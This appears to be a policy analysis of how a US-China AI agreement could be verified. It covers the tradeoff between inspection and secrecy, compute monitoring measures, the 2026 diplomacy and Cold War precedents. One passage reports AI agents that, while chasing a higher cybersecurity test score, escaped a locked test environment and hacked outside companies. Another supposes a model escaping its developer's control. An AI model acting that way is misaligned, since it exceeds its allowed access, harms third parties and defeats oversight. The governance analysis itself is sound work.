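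In the simplest version of their model, one state might arm in secret and the other monitors it. The first state will keep an agreement only if cheating has a lower expected payoff than compliance. This requires a minimum chance that monitors notice an attempt to cheat. If we leave out the discount that Coe and Vaynman apply to future gains, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The monitoring state can offer this saving as a reward for compliance and withdraw it if it discovers cheating. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the attempt.

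With invented values of 0.2 for λ, 10 for S, 40 for G and 1 for k, the left side is 2 + 8τ and the right side is 7, so monitors must have at least a 63 percent chance of noticing cheating. A bigger prize for cheating calls for more inspection, since monitors would need only a 38 percent chance if G, the prize, were 30.

The level of inspection also has a maximum. As inspectors see more, the state that sent them learns more about how to win a conflict or a race, and at some point it would do better by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state can foresee this and won't allow access beyond that point. A workable level of inspection exists if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Otherwise, any inspection thorough enough to reassure one government is too dangerous for the other, and they will not reach an agreement even though both would be better off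 with one. In the example, a state that could safely allow only enough access for a 50 percent chance of detection could sign when the prize is 30 but not when it is 40.

The parties can avoid the problem if spies and satellites provide the minimum monitoring without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman give the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without being invited. If inspection revealed only whether a party was complying, some workable level of inspection would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat.

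How bad the tradeoff is depends largely on what other secrets a state keeps in the same place. In the 1990s the office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not investigate the programmes without learning how to reach him. Iraq obstructed them at sites tied to his security even after it had suspended the programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as proof that it was hiding weapons. Beijing could make the same mistake about an American refusal to open a laboratory.

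Britain's position between the wars was closer to China's today. The Admiralty opposed inspection partly because some stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not knowing this.

Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't obviously favour the inversion. They expect inspection to be safer for a country with a free press and civilian ownership of the sites inspectors would visit. They found that American openness was one reason the United States favoured inspection in the Cold War and the Soviet Union resisted it. Even so, the CIA recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets as early as 1951, and officials had second thoughts about their own proposals in the 1980s. Civilian companies also own America's AI laboratories, and journalists write about them constantly, so the theory suggests that the United States would again favour inspection and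 its rivals would resist it.

But an AI laboratory is an unusual civilian site. In most of Coe and Vaynman's cases, the dangerous secret happens to be near the limited activity, and a careful negotiator might arrange for inspectors to see the activity without seeing the secret. With AI, the limited activity is a training run, and the weights it produces are themselves the secret. A belief that AI could decide the balance of power makes the problem worse, because it raises the reward for cheating, and so the minimum level of inspection needed, and it also raises the value of what an inspector might steal.

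*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same theory to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they connect, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could reveal how fast the country can mobilise compute, where its bottlenecks are, which buildings do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even a series of totals might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. A government could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

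Daley expects these fears to feed on each other. A state that worries about spying hands over less data. Its rival then becomes less sure that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the state worry more about spying. Daley also says that a leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage would have no incentive to join such an arrangement.

### What each measure confirms and what else it reveals

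Three large surveys cover what monitors could establish about AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews. They write that monitors have to confirm four things: that declared models came from the declared training, that those models have the properties the rules require, that owners have accounted for all use of known data centers, and that there are no hidden data centers. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider a wider range of agreements and make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concentrate on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and testing finished models.

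The last column of this table is a judgement based on the difference between American and Chinese secrets, and that judgement does not appear in the surveys.

| Measure | What it confirms | What else it reveals | Who loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and power observation | That a large data center exists, and roughly how much power it uses | Where it is and how fast the owner is building | Neither by much |
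| Chip counts and sales records | The most training a country could do | How short of chips it is, and who supplies them | China |
| Location reports from chips | That declared chips are still in the declared place or region | Possible targets, if the reports are precise, and routes around export controls | China, though both would object for military chips |
| Site visits | How many chips a building holds and how they connect | Layout, suppliers and security arrangements, with a chance to tamper with equipment | The United States, at sites that hold its best models |
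| Checks on what a workload is doing | Whether the chips are training a model, and how large the run is | The pace of experiments, and code and data if the check needs them | The United States |
| Inspectors inside laboratories | Which training and research the staff are doing | Methods, plans, failed experiments and perhaps weights | The United States, by a wide margin |

Observation from a distance reveals the fewest secrets but also gives the weakest evidence of compliance. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods, and Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably check rules about AI development without the other side's cooperation. A training limit therefore can't rely on outside observation as the naval treaties did.

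Chip counts are more useful because few companies make the chips, and their production and sales records give a total to compare with what each country declares. Harack and colleagues point out that the more of its known chips a country can account for, the fewer it has left for undeclared uses. Secret chip production would make the total too low, but it would also take money and engineers away from the country's declared production.

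How sensitive a chip's location is depends on who uses the chip and how exact the report is. Harack and colleagues expect armed forces to refuse to reveal where all their chips are if they see the chips as a source of military power, and expect companies to mind much less. But attacks on data centers may make companies mind more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March 2026. Scher and Thiergart note that chips could be made to report only a general location, which would be less useful to anyone choosing targets.

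On a site visit, inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure that none left. This is mostly harmless in a building full of idle or ordinary commercial machines. But Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn that a person with regular access to a server room could plant a listening device or replace a component. They count model weights among the most important things that data centers hold. They also note that in 2024 the US government closed a data site in Wyoming because it had Chinese owners and was close to nuclear missiles. It would presumably also object to Chinese inspectors working near its best models.

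Checks on workloads come closest to testing a training limit directly, and they show the tradeoff between accuracy and secrecy most clearly. Scher and Thiergart describe one method in which a monitor reruns part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust, which requires the owner to hand over some of that work. Another method is to infer what the chips are doing from outside measurements such as power use, which reveals less. They think this would be difficult against a well-resourced state but more feasible if the owner allowed temporary access to its code, so some of the accuracy depends on giving up secrecy. They are more hopeful about restricting the flow of data between groups of chips, so that the groups can answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need physical access to confirm the restriction but would not need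 to see any code.

Laboratory inspection can check compliance with rules that have little to do with the amount of compute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside leading AI companies in each other's countries, with permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. They could then enforce rules that are almost impossible to check by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems that do AI research on their own, or limits on the later stages of training that give a model particular skills.

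The measures also differ in how soon they could start. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules about data center computations today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Baker and colleagues find that monitoring features built into chips, and separate devices attached to them, need substantial research before anyone can rely on them. Staff interviews and whistleblower protections need much less preparation. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin at once, and that extra access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

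An agreement signed soon would be awkward for the United States, as the leader. It would have to rely heavily on inspectors walking around buildings and asking questions, and those methods would expose more American secrets than any other method would.

### Counting chips and guarding laboratories

The table suggests a partial inversion. The United States would have good reason to ask for chip counts and sales records, which reveal more about China's weaknesses than its own, and to oppose foreign inspectors in its laboratories. China's interests would run the other way. (Whether Beijing would actually ask to enter American laboratories is less certain, since reciprocity would bring Americans into Chinese ones, and it has its own objections to chip tracking.)

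Chip counts don't work equally well on both countries. In the earlier example, the leader has 10 units of compute, the laggard has 3, and neither may train on more than 4. A reliable count of the laggard's chips is enough to confirm that it is complying, because a country with 3 units can't train on more than 4. But the leader could be training on all 10 of its units, so the laggard also has to see how the leader is using the other 6.

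So under an equal ceiling, the more intrusive checks fall on the country with more chips, whose secrets are also worth more. The laggard could argue, with some justification, that its demand for those checks is fair. Its advantage would last only until its own chip stock grew past the ceiling, when the leader would want to see the laggard's workloads too.

A freeze on the number of chips would suit the leader much better. Inspectors would only have to count the chips and would never need to know what any of them was running. The leader therefore has two reasons to prefer a freeze, which would protect its secrets as well as preserve its lead.

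Washington might therefore take a verification-first position on chips but resist verification of laboratories at any stage. This would differ from the Soviet position of 1946. Moscow offered early limits in place of early inspection, and those limits would have required the United States to give up its bombs. An American government that refused to open its laboratories would have little reason to offer early limits, because a training ceiling would restrict it more than China and it would still fear hidden Chinese chips. Its reluctance would probably lead to no agreement on rules that only laboratory inspectors could check, rather than to an American limits-first proposal.

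### Would a confident leader still ask for inspection?

This case assumes that inspectors would learn secrets. A leader that trusted its own security might doubt that. If a company kept its weights on locked-down machines and its research notes out of sight, it could let foreigners count chips and read power meters with little worry, and the United States could go back to asking for inspection before limits.

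American laboratories don't seem to be in that position. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the government was doing too little to protect AI companies from foreign spies (*Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, Defense One, 2026). Lohn describes many of these companies as relative upstarts that have little experience of sophisticated espionage and depend on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology for their business.

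AI Frontiers draws the opposite conclusion from the same weakness. Employees change jobs, publish papers and post their breakthroughs on company message boards, and a foreign state can bribe them or hack their employers. If American secrets are leaking to China anyway, official inspectors would give away little more. Harack and colleagues argue more generally that an inspection involves no tradeoff if it reveals only what a rival's spies already know.

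The leaks are probably incomplete, which weakens that argument. Chinese developers would have little reason to run thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers if they could routinely get its weights. Inspectors could also see current experiments, while departing employees mostly remember older ones. Even if AI Frontiers is right about today, Washington is under pressure to stop the leaks, and each one it stopped would make an inspector's access more valuable. Fear of inspection is likely to be strongest where security can keep out most thieves but can't limit what an official inspector learns.

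Neutral inspectors might help a little. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could look at everything and report only whether a state was complying. But both governments would have to trust that the other had not recruited the third party's staff, and officials in both capitals will remember that the CIA reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

The United States also can't refuse all inspection, because it still has to worry about hidden Chinese chips, and Beijing is unlikely to accept intrusive visits that go only one way. American officials might accept some exposure if they came to fear a secret Chinese project more than the theft of their own models. Vaynman has since argued, in a 2026 book, that leadership changes and social unrest can prompt rivals to take calculated risks on agreements with intensive verification, so the exposure a government will tolerate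 can change.

The more promising reply is to use narrow checks, which would confirm that no training run had passed the ceiling and reveal very little else. If they worked, the leader could safely insist on verification first, as it did in 1946. The checks aren't ready, but the leader could propose developing them first and discussing limits afterwards. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that a leader may refuse joint work that helps a rival catch up or exposes sensitive information, but they judge verification research to be one of the safer subjects.

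Beijing would have reason to dislike even a sincere proposal of this kind. As with the Baruch Plan, the leader would give up nothing while it waited, because American companies could keep training models while engineers tested the monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart think one type of device could be ready in under two years, while the more ambitious systems that Harack and colleagues describe might take about five. At the present doubling time of nine months, the world would be adding AI computing capacity about six times as fast after two years and about a hundred times as fast after five.

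## The case that neither government wants limits

Washington and Beijing can disagree over whether inspection or limits should come first only if they are negotiating limits. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits, at least in public, and both said they wanted to disarm. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and announced nothing that would stop either country from training any model it likes. Trump argues against slowing AI down, and Beijing has dismissed American calls for a slowdown.

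### An agreement to talk, May 2026

The two governments had held formal talks on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached before the new talks. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

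Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no agenda. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, quotes Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, as saying that the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors. Halting proliferation would restrict who can get a finished model, but not what the United States or China could build.

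Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". He could have meant anything from safety tests to a ceiling on training. Quartz (2026) reported that by July Beijing wanted technical talks rather than political ones and was still deciding which ministries to send.

Some Americans valued the talks mainly as a source of information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials argued the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Soviet negotiators used to refuse inspection for a similar reason, arguing that it would reveal too much about their own country.

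### "Pacing the Frontier"

The year's most prominent request for a way to limit AI came from the companies that build it. On 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

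A week later, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which is reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies, though OpenAI's endorsement was conditional. OpenAI expected that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

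The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down now, and they disagreed about what should happen later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. It also reports that John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the laboratories would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

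The letter also implies that the world would build the tools first and decide on a slowdown afterwards, while American companies kept training. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the laboratories want government-backed arrangements that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. That is close to a verification-first position, and it comes from the leader's side, as the older pattern would predict. But employees and companies took this position, and they can't negotiate with China.

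### Incidents and transparency, September 2026

In mid-September China's minister of state security published an essay on six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of its political regime. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that Beijing rejected US calls to slow AI development even as it gave this warning. Those calls probably came from American companies and campaigners, because the White House also opposed slowing down. Trump's stated reason was that slowing down would help China catch up, according to Sedensky (2026) in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*.

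Sedensky was reporting on talks in New York on 20 September between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier. Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He said "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the world's top two AI powers was very important, but did not say what either side should disclose. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the trade exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, but Sedensky notes that Xinhua gave no specifics about AI.

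Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Chinese foreign ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. The two sides agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the White House's wording next to the Chinese version. The two are almost the same, but the White House's has "by November" instead of "in November", and "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, instead of AI. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Neither passage contains a limit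 or the word "transparency", which Bessent had stressed five days earlier.

Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would count, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

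The presidents met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The same day, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump told the leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control the technology.

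The next day, Bessent described a more concrete agreement to CNBC. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But more than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. An outsider can't see whether a human approved a strike, so each government would have to trust the other's word.

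Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Tariff cuts are still unsettled, and the presidents plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### What each side asked for

The table sorts the year's main requests by whether they would give the other side information, restrict what a government or company may do, or do neither.

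| Date in 2026 | Request | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Bessent: keep powerful models from non-state actors | A limit on access to models | An agreement to talk |
| 17 July | Xi: stop "overstretching" national security in AI | Neither, since it would loosen existing limits | Washington tightened its chip controls in November |
| 28 July | Company employees: build tools for pacing AI | Neither yet, though a later limit would need the tools | Addressed to Washington only |
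| 20 September | Bessent: notices of AI incidents | Transparency about incidents | A communication channel |
| 20 September | Bessent: more transparency between the top two powers | Transparency, contents unspecified | A dialogue to exchange views |
| 19 November | Xi: coordinate to keep AI under human control | Neither, as stated | No details |
| 19 November | Human involvement in major military decisions | A limit on military use | Agreed, according to Bessent |

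None of these requests would restrict training, and none clearly includes compute transparency. A government could report every serious accident without disclosing how many chips it has.

Washington did behave a little like the Cold War leader, because it asked for information without offering to restrain itself, as Eisenhower had done on a much bigger scale with Open Skies. Moscow responded by demanding limits on the leader first, but Beijing has not. Xi has instead complained about restrictions on China.

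China's silence is a little surprising, because an equal ceiling that restrained only the leading AI power would suit it. Beijing may see no point in asking for a ceiling that Trump would refuse.

The United States hasn't proposed a freeze either, even though a freeze would preserve its lead. The most likely reason is that it already restricts China's growth in compute without restricting its own.

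### Export controls as a limit nobody negotiated

Export controls are the closest thing to a compute limit now in force between the two countries. The United States decides which chips China may buy, with help from allies that make much of the chipmaking equipment. China has no say in these rules, and American companies face no matching restriction.

Controls can have a large effect on a race. In the invented example from earlier, the leader has 10 units of compute and the laggard has 3. If both stocks doubled every nine months without controls, the leader would have 160 units and the laggard 48 after three years, or four doublings. If controls slowed the laggard's doubling time to 18 months, it would have only 12. The leader's advantage would grow from about 3 to 1 to about 13 to 1 without the leader giving up any training runs, and no laggard would agree to that in a treaty.

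The controls are still weaker than an agreed training limit in some ways. They restrict the supply of chips but not their use, so China is free to train as large a model as its chips allow. China also never agreed to the controls and has strong reasons to evade them, so the United States has to find out where chips go. That gives it another reason to want transparency. In a sense, the United States has put limits first, but only on its rival, and wants information afterwards to enforce them.

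In November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Chinese laboratories still rely on rented computing power to train their best models, so this rule could hurt them more than a ban on sales. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes that the meeting left open.

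Xi made his objection at a conference in Shanghai in July, where he opposed "placing one's own security above that of other countries" (Ng and Chan, 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). He did not offer anything in return for an end to the controls. We can therefore only guess that Beijing would make their removal a condition for disclosing its compute, but there are good reasons to expect it.

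While the controls last, a chip count would help Washington enforce a limit that Beijing rejects. Lifting them is also the main concession Washington could offer that China clearly wants and that wouldn't require American companies to stop training. The September text commits both countries to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", a phrase Chinese diplomats could use to support that demand.

If Beijing made that demand, the two governments could argue about order without either of them wanting a training limit. The United States would probably want to inspect China's chips before it relaxed any controls, and China would want the controls removed before it allowed inspection. The dispute would then be about whether to inspect before or after lifting a limit, whereas in the Cold War it was about whether to inspect before or after imposing one.

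However, the trade might not be worth much to either side. Trump allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, under licence, but Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few while trying to build their own. Beijing was already suspicious of the H20, an earlier American export chip. If China is determined to depend on its own hardware, it may care less about buying Nvidia's chips than about getting chipmaking machines and rented computing, which Washington would be even less willing to allow.

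The two governments have also kept AI out of their trade talks. The board of trade they set up in 2026 deals with "non-sensitive goods". The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* suggests that this excludes advanced chips, AI and export controls. Officials who wanted to exchange chips for transparency would first need another forum to discuss it.

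### The test ban of 1963

Governments have sometimes agreed on a limit without settling their dispute over inspection. In the Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and Under Water (1963), the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in those three places. They could still test underground as long as no radioactive debris spread beyond their own territory.

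Each side could watch for the banned tests from outside the other's territory by sampling the air for fallout and using satellites and underwater microphones. Small underground tests were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Early in 1963, Moscow was offering up to three visits a year, while Washington wanted seven. That summer the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for visits, and finished the text in less than two weeks.

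The 1963 test ban treaty did not require inspections, but it was a much weaker limit than a full ban because it allowed underground tests. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground. China, then a little over a year from its first bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud that protected the nuclear powers' monopoly, which suggests that a country that is behind can resent a limit even when it involves no inspections.

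A similar deal on AI would have to cover something outsiders can see, which rules out training runs but not the online release of a model's weights. The two governments could agree to stop their companies from publishing the weights of models that are especially good at, say, hacking. They wouldn't need inspectors to check for public releases, though they would miss copies passed on privately.

This would fit Bessent's aim of keeping powerful models from non-state actors. It would mostly affect China, whose companies publish the best open-weight models. Beijing might accept it anyway if it was already planning to close its best models, as some reports suggest. Such an agreement seems more likely than a training limit in the next year or so, and neither side would have to admit inspectors. But both countries could still train whatever they wanted privately.

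The comparison with 1963 is also limited because the three nuclear powers in those talks, which began in 1958, already said they wanted a test ban. Restricting the ban to tests they could monitor from outside removed an obstacle to that shared goal. Making a training limit easier to monitor wouldn't give Trump or Xi a reason to want one.

### What an incident or a new Congress could change

The case holds up well as a description of 2026 but is less reliable as a forecast, because opinions about AI can change within weeks. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast progress, said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". OpenAI paused its model training in response. Altman later said the world might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt, and told reporters he had discussed the need with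 White House officials.

The Trump administration has also acted against its own stated preferences. After Anthropic revealed in April that its Mythos model could find and exploit serious software flaws, the government began to control which advanced models companies could release. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of another. These limits applied to release rather than training, and only to American companies. Still, a government that opposed regulation imposed them within months of one alarming discovery, so Trump's speeches may not reliably predict what he would do after a worse one.

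The break-in did much less to bring the two governments together. Two months after OpenAI disclosed it, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, while Trump continued to dismiss the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). So far, a serious incident has moved some companies towards limits, but the two governments have only moved towards notifying each other of incidents.

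The next incident could also push the two governments further apart. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused damage in both countries, each might decide that the other's models were as dangerous as its own. But if American officials traced an attack to a Chinese model, they would more likely tighten chip controls and try to extend their lead. Bessent was already citing cyberattacks that used Chinese models as a reason to stay ahead.

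Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think shifting politics in Washington and the new chip curbs could test the truce with Beijing. The new majority can hold hearings on AI and pay for research into verification, but it can't negotiate with China, and Trump can veto its bills. It could even make a bargain harder if Congress wrote the chip controls into law without letting the president waive them, because Trump could then no longer offer to lift them in exchange for transparency.

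The speed of the 1963 test ban is only partly encouraging. Washington and Moscow signed it less than ten months after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened them both. But they had already spent years on the technical questions, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban before the crisis began. Washington and Beijing have no draft limit on AI training and no tested way to check one. This lack of preparation is the best argument for the "Pacing the Frontier" proposal, even for people who hope nobody will ever use the tools.

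Without that preparation, a crisis that made both governments want a ceiling would force them to choose an order quickly. If reliable checks take five years to build, as Harack and colleagues estimate, the governments could impose the ceiling at once and rely on crude checks, such as chip counts and visits, or keep training while engineers built better ones. An American government would have reason to start early if it feared its own models, but would probably insist on waiting, as Baruch did, if it mainly feared China.

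## Did rank or secrecy decide the Cold War positions?

From 1946 to 1962, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons, but it was also much more open. Either difference could explain why Washington wanted inspection first and Moscow did not. With only one pair of countries to compare, we can't tell which difference mattered, so the Cold War is weak evidence for a claim about what leaders and laggards want.

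If rank decided the positions, the weaker state would resist early inspection for fear that the leader would exploit what it learned. If secrecy decided them, a state would resist when inspectors would see a lot that it normally hides, whether it was ahead or behind. John Newhouse, who wrote a history of the first strategic arms talks, partly supported the secrecy explanation. In a passage that Perry quotes, he argued that Soviet negotiators disliked inspection partly because they had little to gain from it, since the United States concealed so little. *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (Shearer, 1984) lists public sources available to Moscow, including congressional hearings, Defense Department reports and *Aviation Week*.

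The two explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If rank decides, we should expect Beijing to object less to inspection as it catches up, and Washington to keep asking for inspection as long as it leads. If secrecy decides, catching up would change little, and each government's attitude would depend on what it hides in the places inspectors want to visit. To test the two explanations, we need cases where rank changed and secrecy didn't, or the reverse. The later Cold War has a few, though none is a perfect test.

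### Counting the proposals

SIPRI reports that the United States made 22 verification proposals, 20 of which included intrusive methods such as on-site inspection. The Soviet Union made only 9 proposals, of which 6 included such methods. The two countries also jointly proposed four measures with intrusive elements.

These numbers confirm that the United States was much keener on inspection than the Soviet Union. They also disprove a common claim by American officials that the Soviet Union had never been willing to discuss inspection. But offers made for show are counted the same as serious ones, and some of the six Soviet proposals were part of schemes for general and complete disarmament, which nobody expected to succeed.

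Between 1960 and 1980, the Soviet Union went from far behind to roughly equal, but neither side's rate of proposing on-site inspection changed noticeably. This is only weak evidence against rank as the explanation, because there were just six Soviet proposals in which to look for a trend.

### The Soviet shift of 1955

The Soviet Union moved a long way towards Western terms in 1955, while it was still behind the United States and still secretive. *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* (Clemens and Griffiths, 1965) dates the shift from September 1954, when the Soviet Union stopped insisting on an unconditional ban on nuclear weapons before anything else. It returned to that demand in February 1955 and dropped it again in March.

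On 10 May the Soviet Union accepted the Western figures for the size of armies, the Western timing for nuclear disarmament, and a single control body in place of two. It also offered to allow international control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields during the first stage of disarmament, to warn of a surprise attack. Jules Moch, the French delegate, said the offer looked "too good to be true".

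The remaining differences were mostly about inspection. Western governments wanted inspectors in place before each stage began and the control body to decide when the next stage could start. The Soviet Union wanted inspectors to arrive as each stage began, and a fixed timetable of six to twelve months per stage. The Western plan let inspectors go wherever their duties required, while under the Soviet plan the parties would specify the sites. The Soviet government argued in its text that distrust was still too great for states to open their industrial plants to foreigners. It also admitted that a state could hide bombs from any inspectors, and Premier Bulganin remarked that "it is possible to have controllers, but not to exert control".

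Moscow was therefore willing to let foreigners watch its railways but not enter its factories. Secrecy explains that distinction fairly well, because an observer at a railway junction can see an army mobilising but learns little about how a country makes weapons. Neither secrecy nor rank explains why Moscow changed its position when it did. SIPRI connects Moscow's new flexibility with the change of leadership after Stalin's death in 1953. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow may also have meant the May offer to improve the atmosphere for a summit, to which the West invited it on the same day. A new leader can evidently change a government's position on inspection without any change in the balance of power.

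After winning several of the concessions it wanted, the United States withdrew its own offers. The Western delegations adjourned the talks on 18 May over Soviet protests, and in July Eisenhower shifted the discussion to his Open Skies proposal. On 6 September the American delegate, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every disarmament position his government had taken before the summit.

### Hiding a small missile force

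The clearest case of a laggard hiding weakness came a few years later. After launching Sputnik in 1957, the Soviet Union had only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States, but Khrushchev boasted about its missiles, and many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960. On 21 September 1961, one day after McCloy and Zorin published their agreed principles, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers.

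At the time, Zorin was refusing to let inspectors count the weapons that states kept. He may have believed everything he said about espionage, but a count would also have exposed the bluff.

Rank and secrecy together shaped the Soviet position. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles, and because it was a closed country, it could hide how few it had. An open country with so few missiles would have had trouble keeping that secret for a year, so it would have had less to lose from inspection. China's shortage of advanced chips could give it the same reason to oppose inspection today, although outsiders already know roughly how large the shortage is.

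This kind of secrecy can also backfire. Shearer argued that frightening a rival with exaggerated strength helps only in the short term, because the rival arms against what it fears. If the Chinese government encouraged Washington to overestimate China's computing power, Washington might tighten export controls.

### Satellites and parity

The Soviet Union at first called American reconnaissance satellites illegal, treating them as spy planes at a higher altitude. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* recounts that the Soviets dropped the objection in 1963 and never explained why. That July, according to Perry, Khrushchev suggested to the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could check a nuclear test ban in place of on-site inspection.

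In 1963 the Soviet Union was still well behind in long-range missiles, so parity in weapons can't explain why it accepted satellite monitoring. But by then it had its own photographic satellites. SIPRI thinks Soviet leaders realised these were as useful to them as American satellites were to Washington, and could also watch third countries. It also helped that a satellite is hard to interfere with short of attacking it. A country that is behind may accept monitoring well before it catches up in weapons, if it can do the same monitoring itself and can't easily stop its rival's.

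The Soviet Union reached rough parity in strategic weapons around 1970 and became somewhat more forthcoming. In the agreements of 1972, both sides promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means of verification or obstruct them by deliberate concealment. Later in the decade, Soviet negotiators handed over official numbers for their bombers and missile launchers. SIPRI quotes the head of their delegation, Vladimir Semyonov, as saying that this had "just repealed four hundred years of Russian history".

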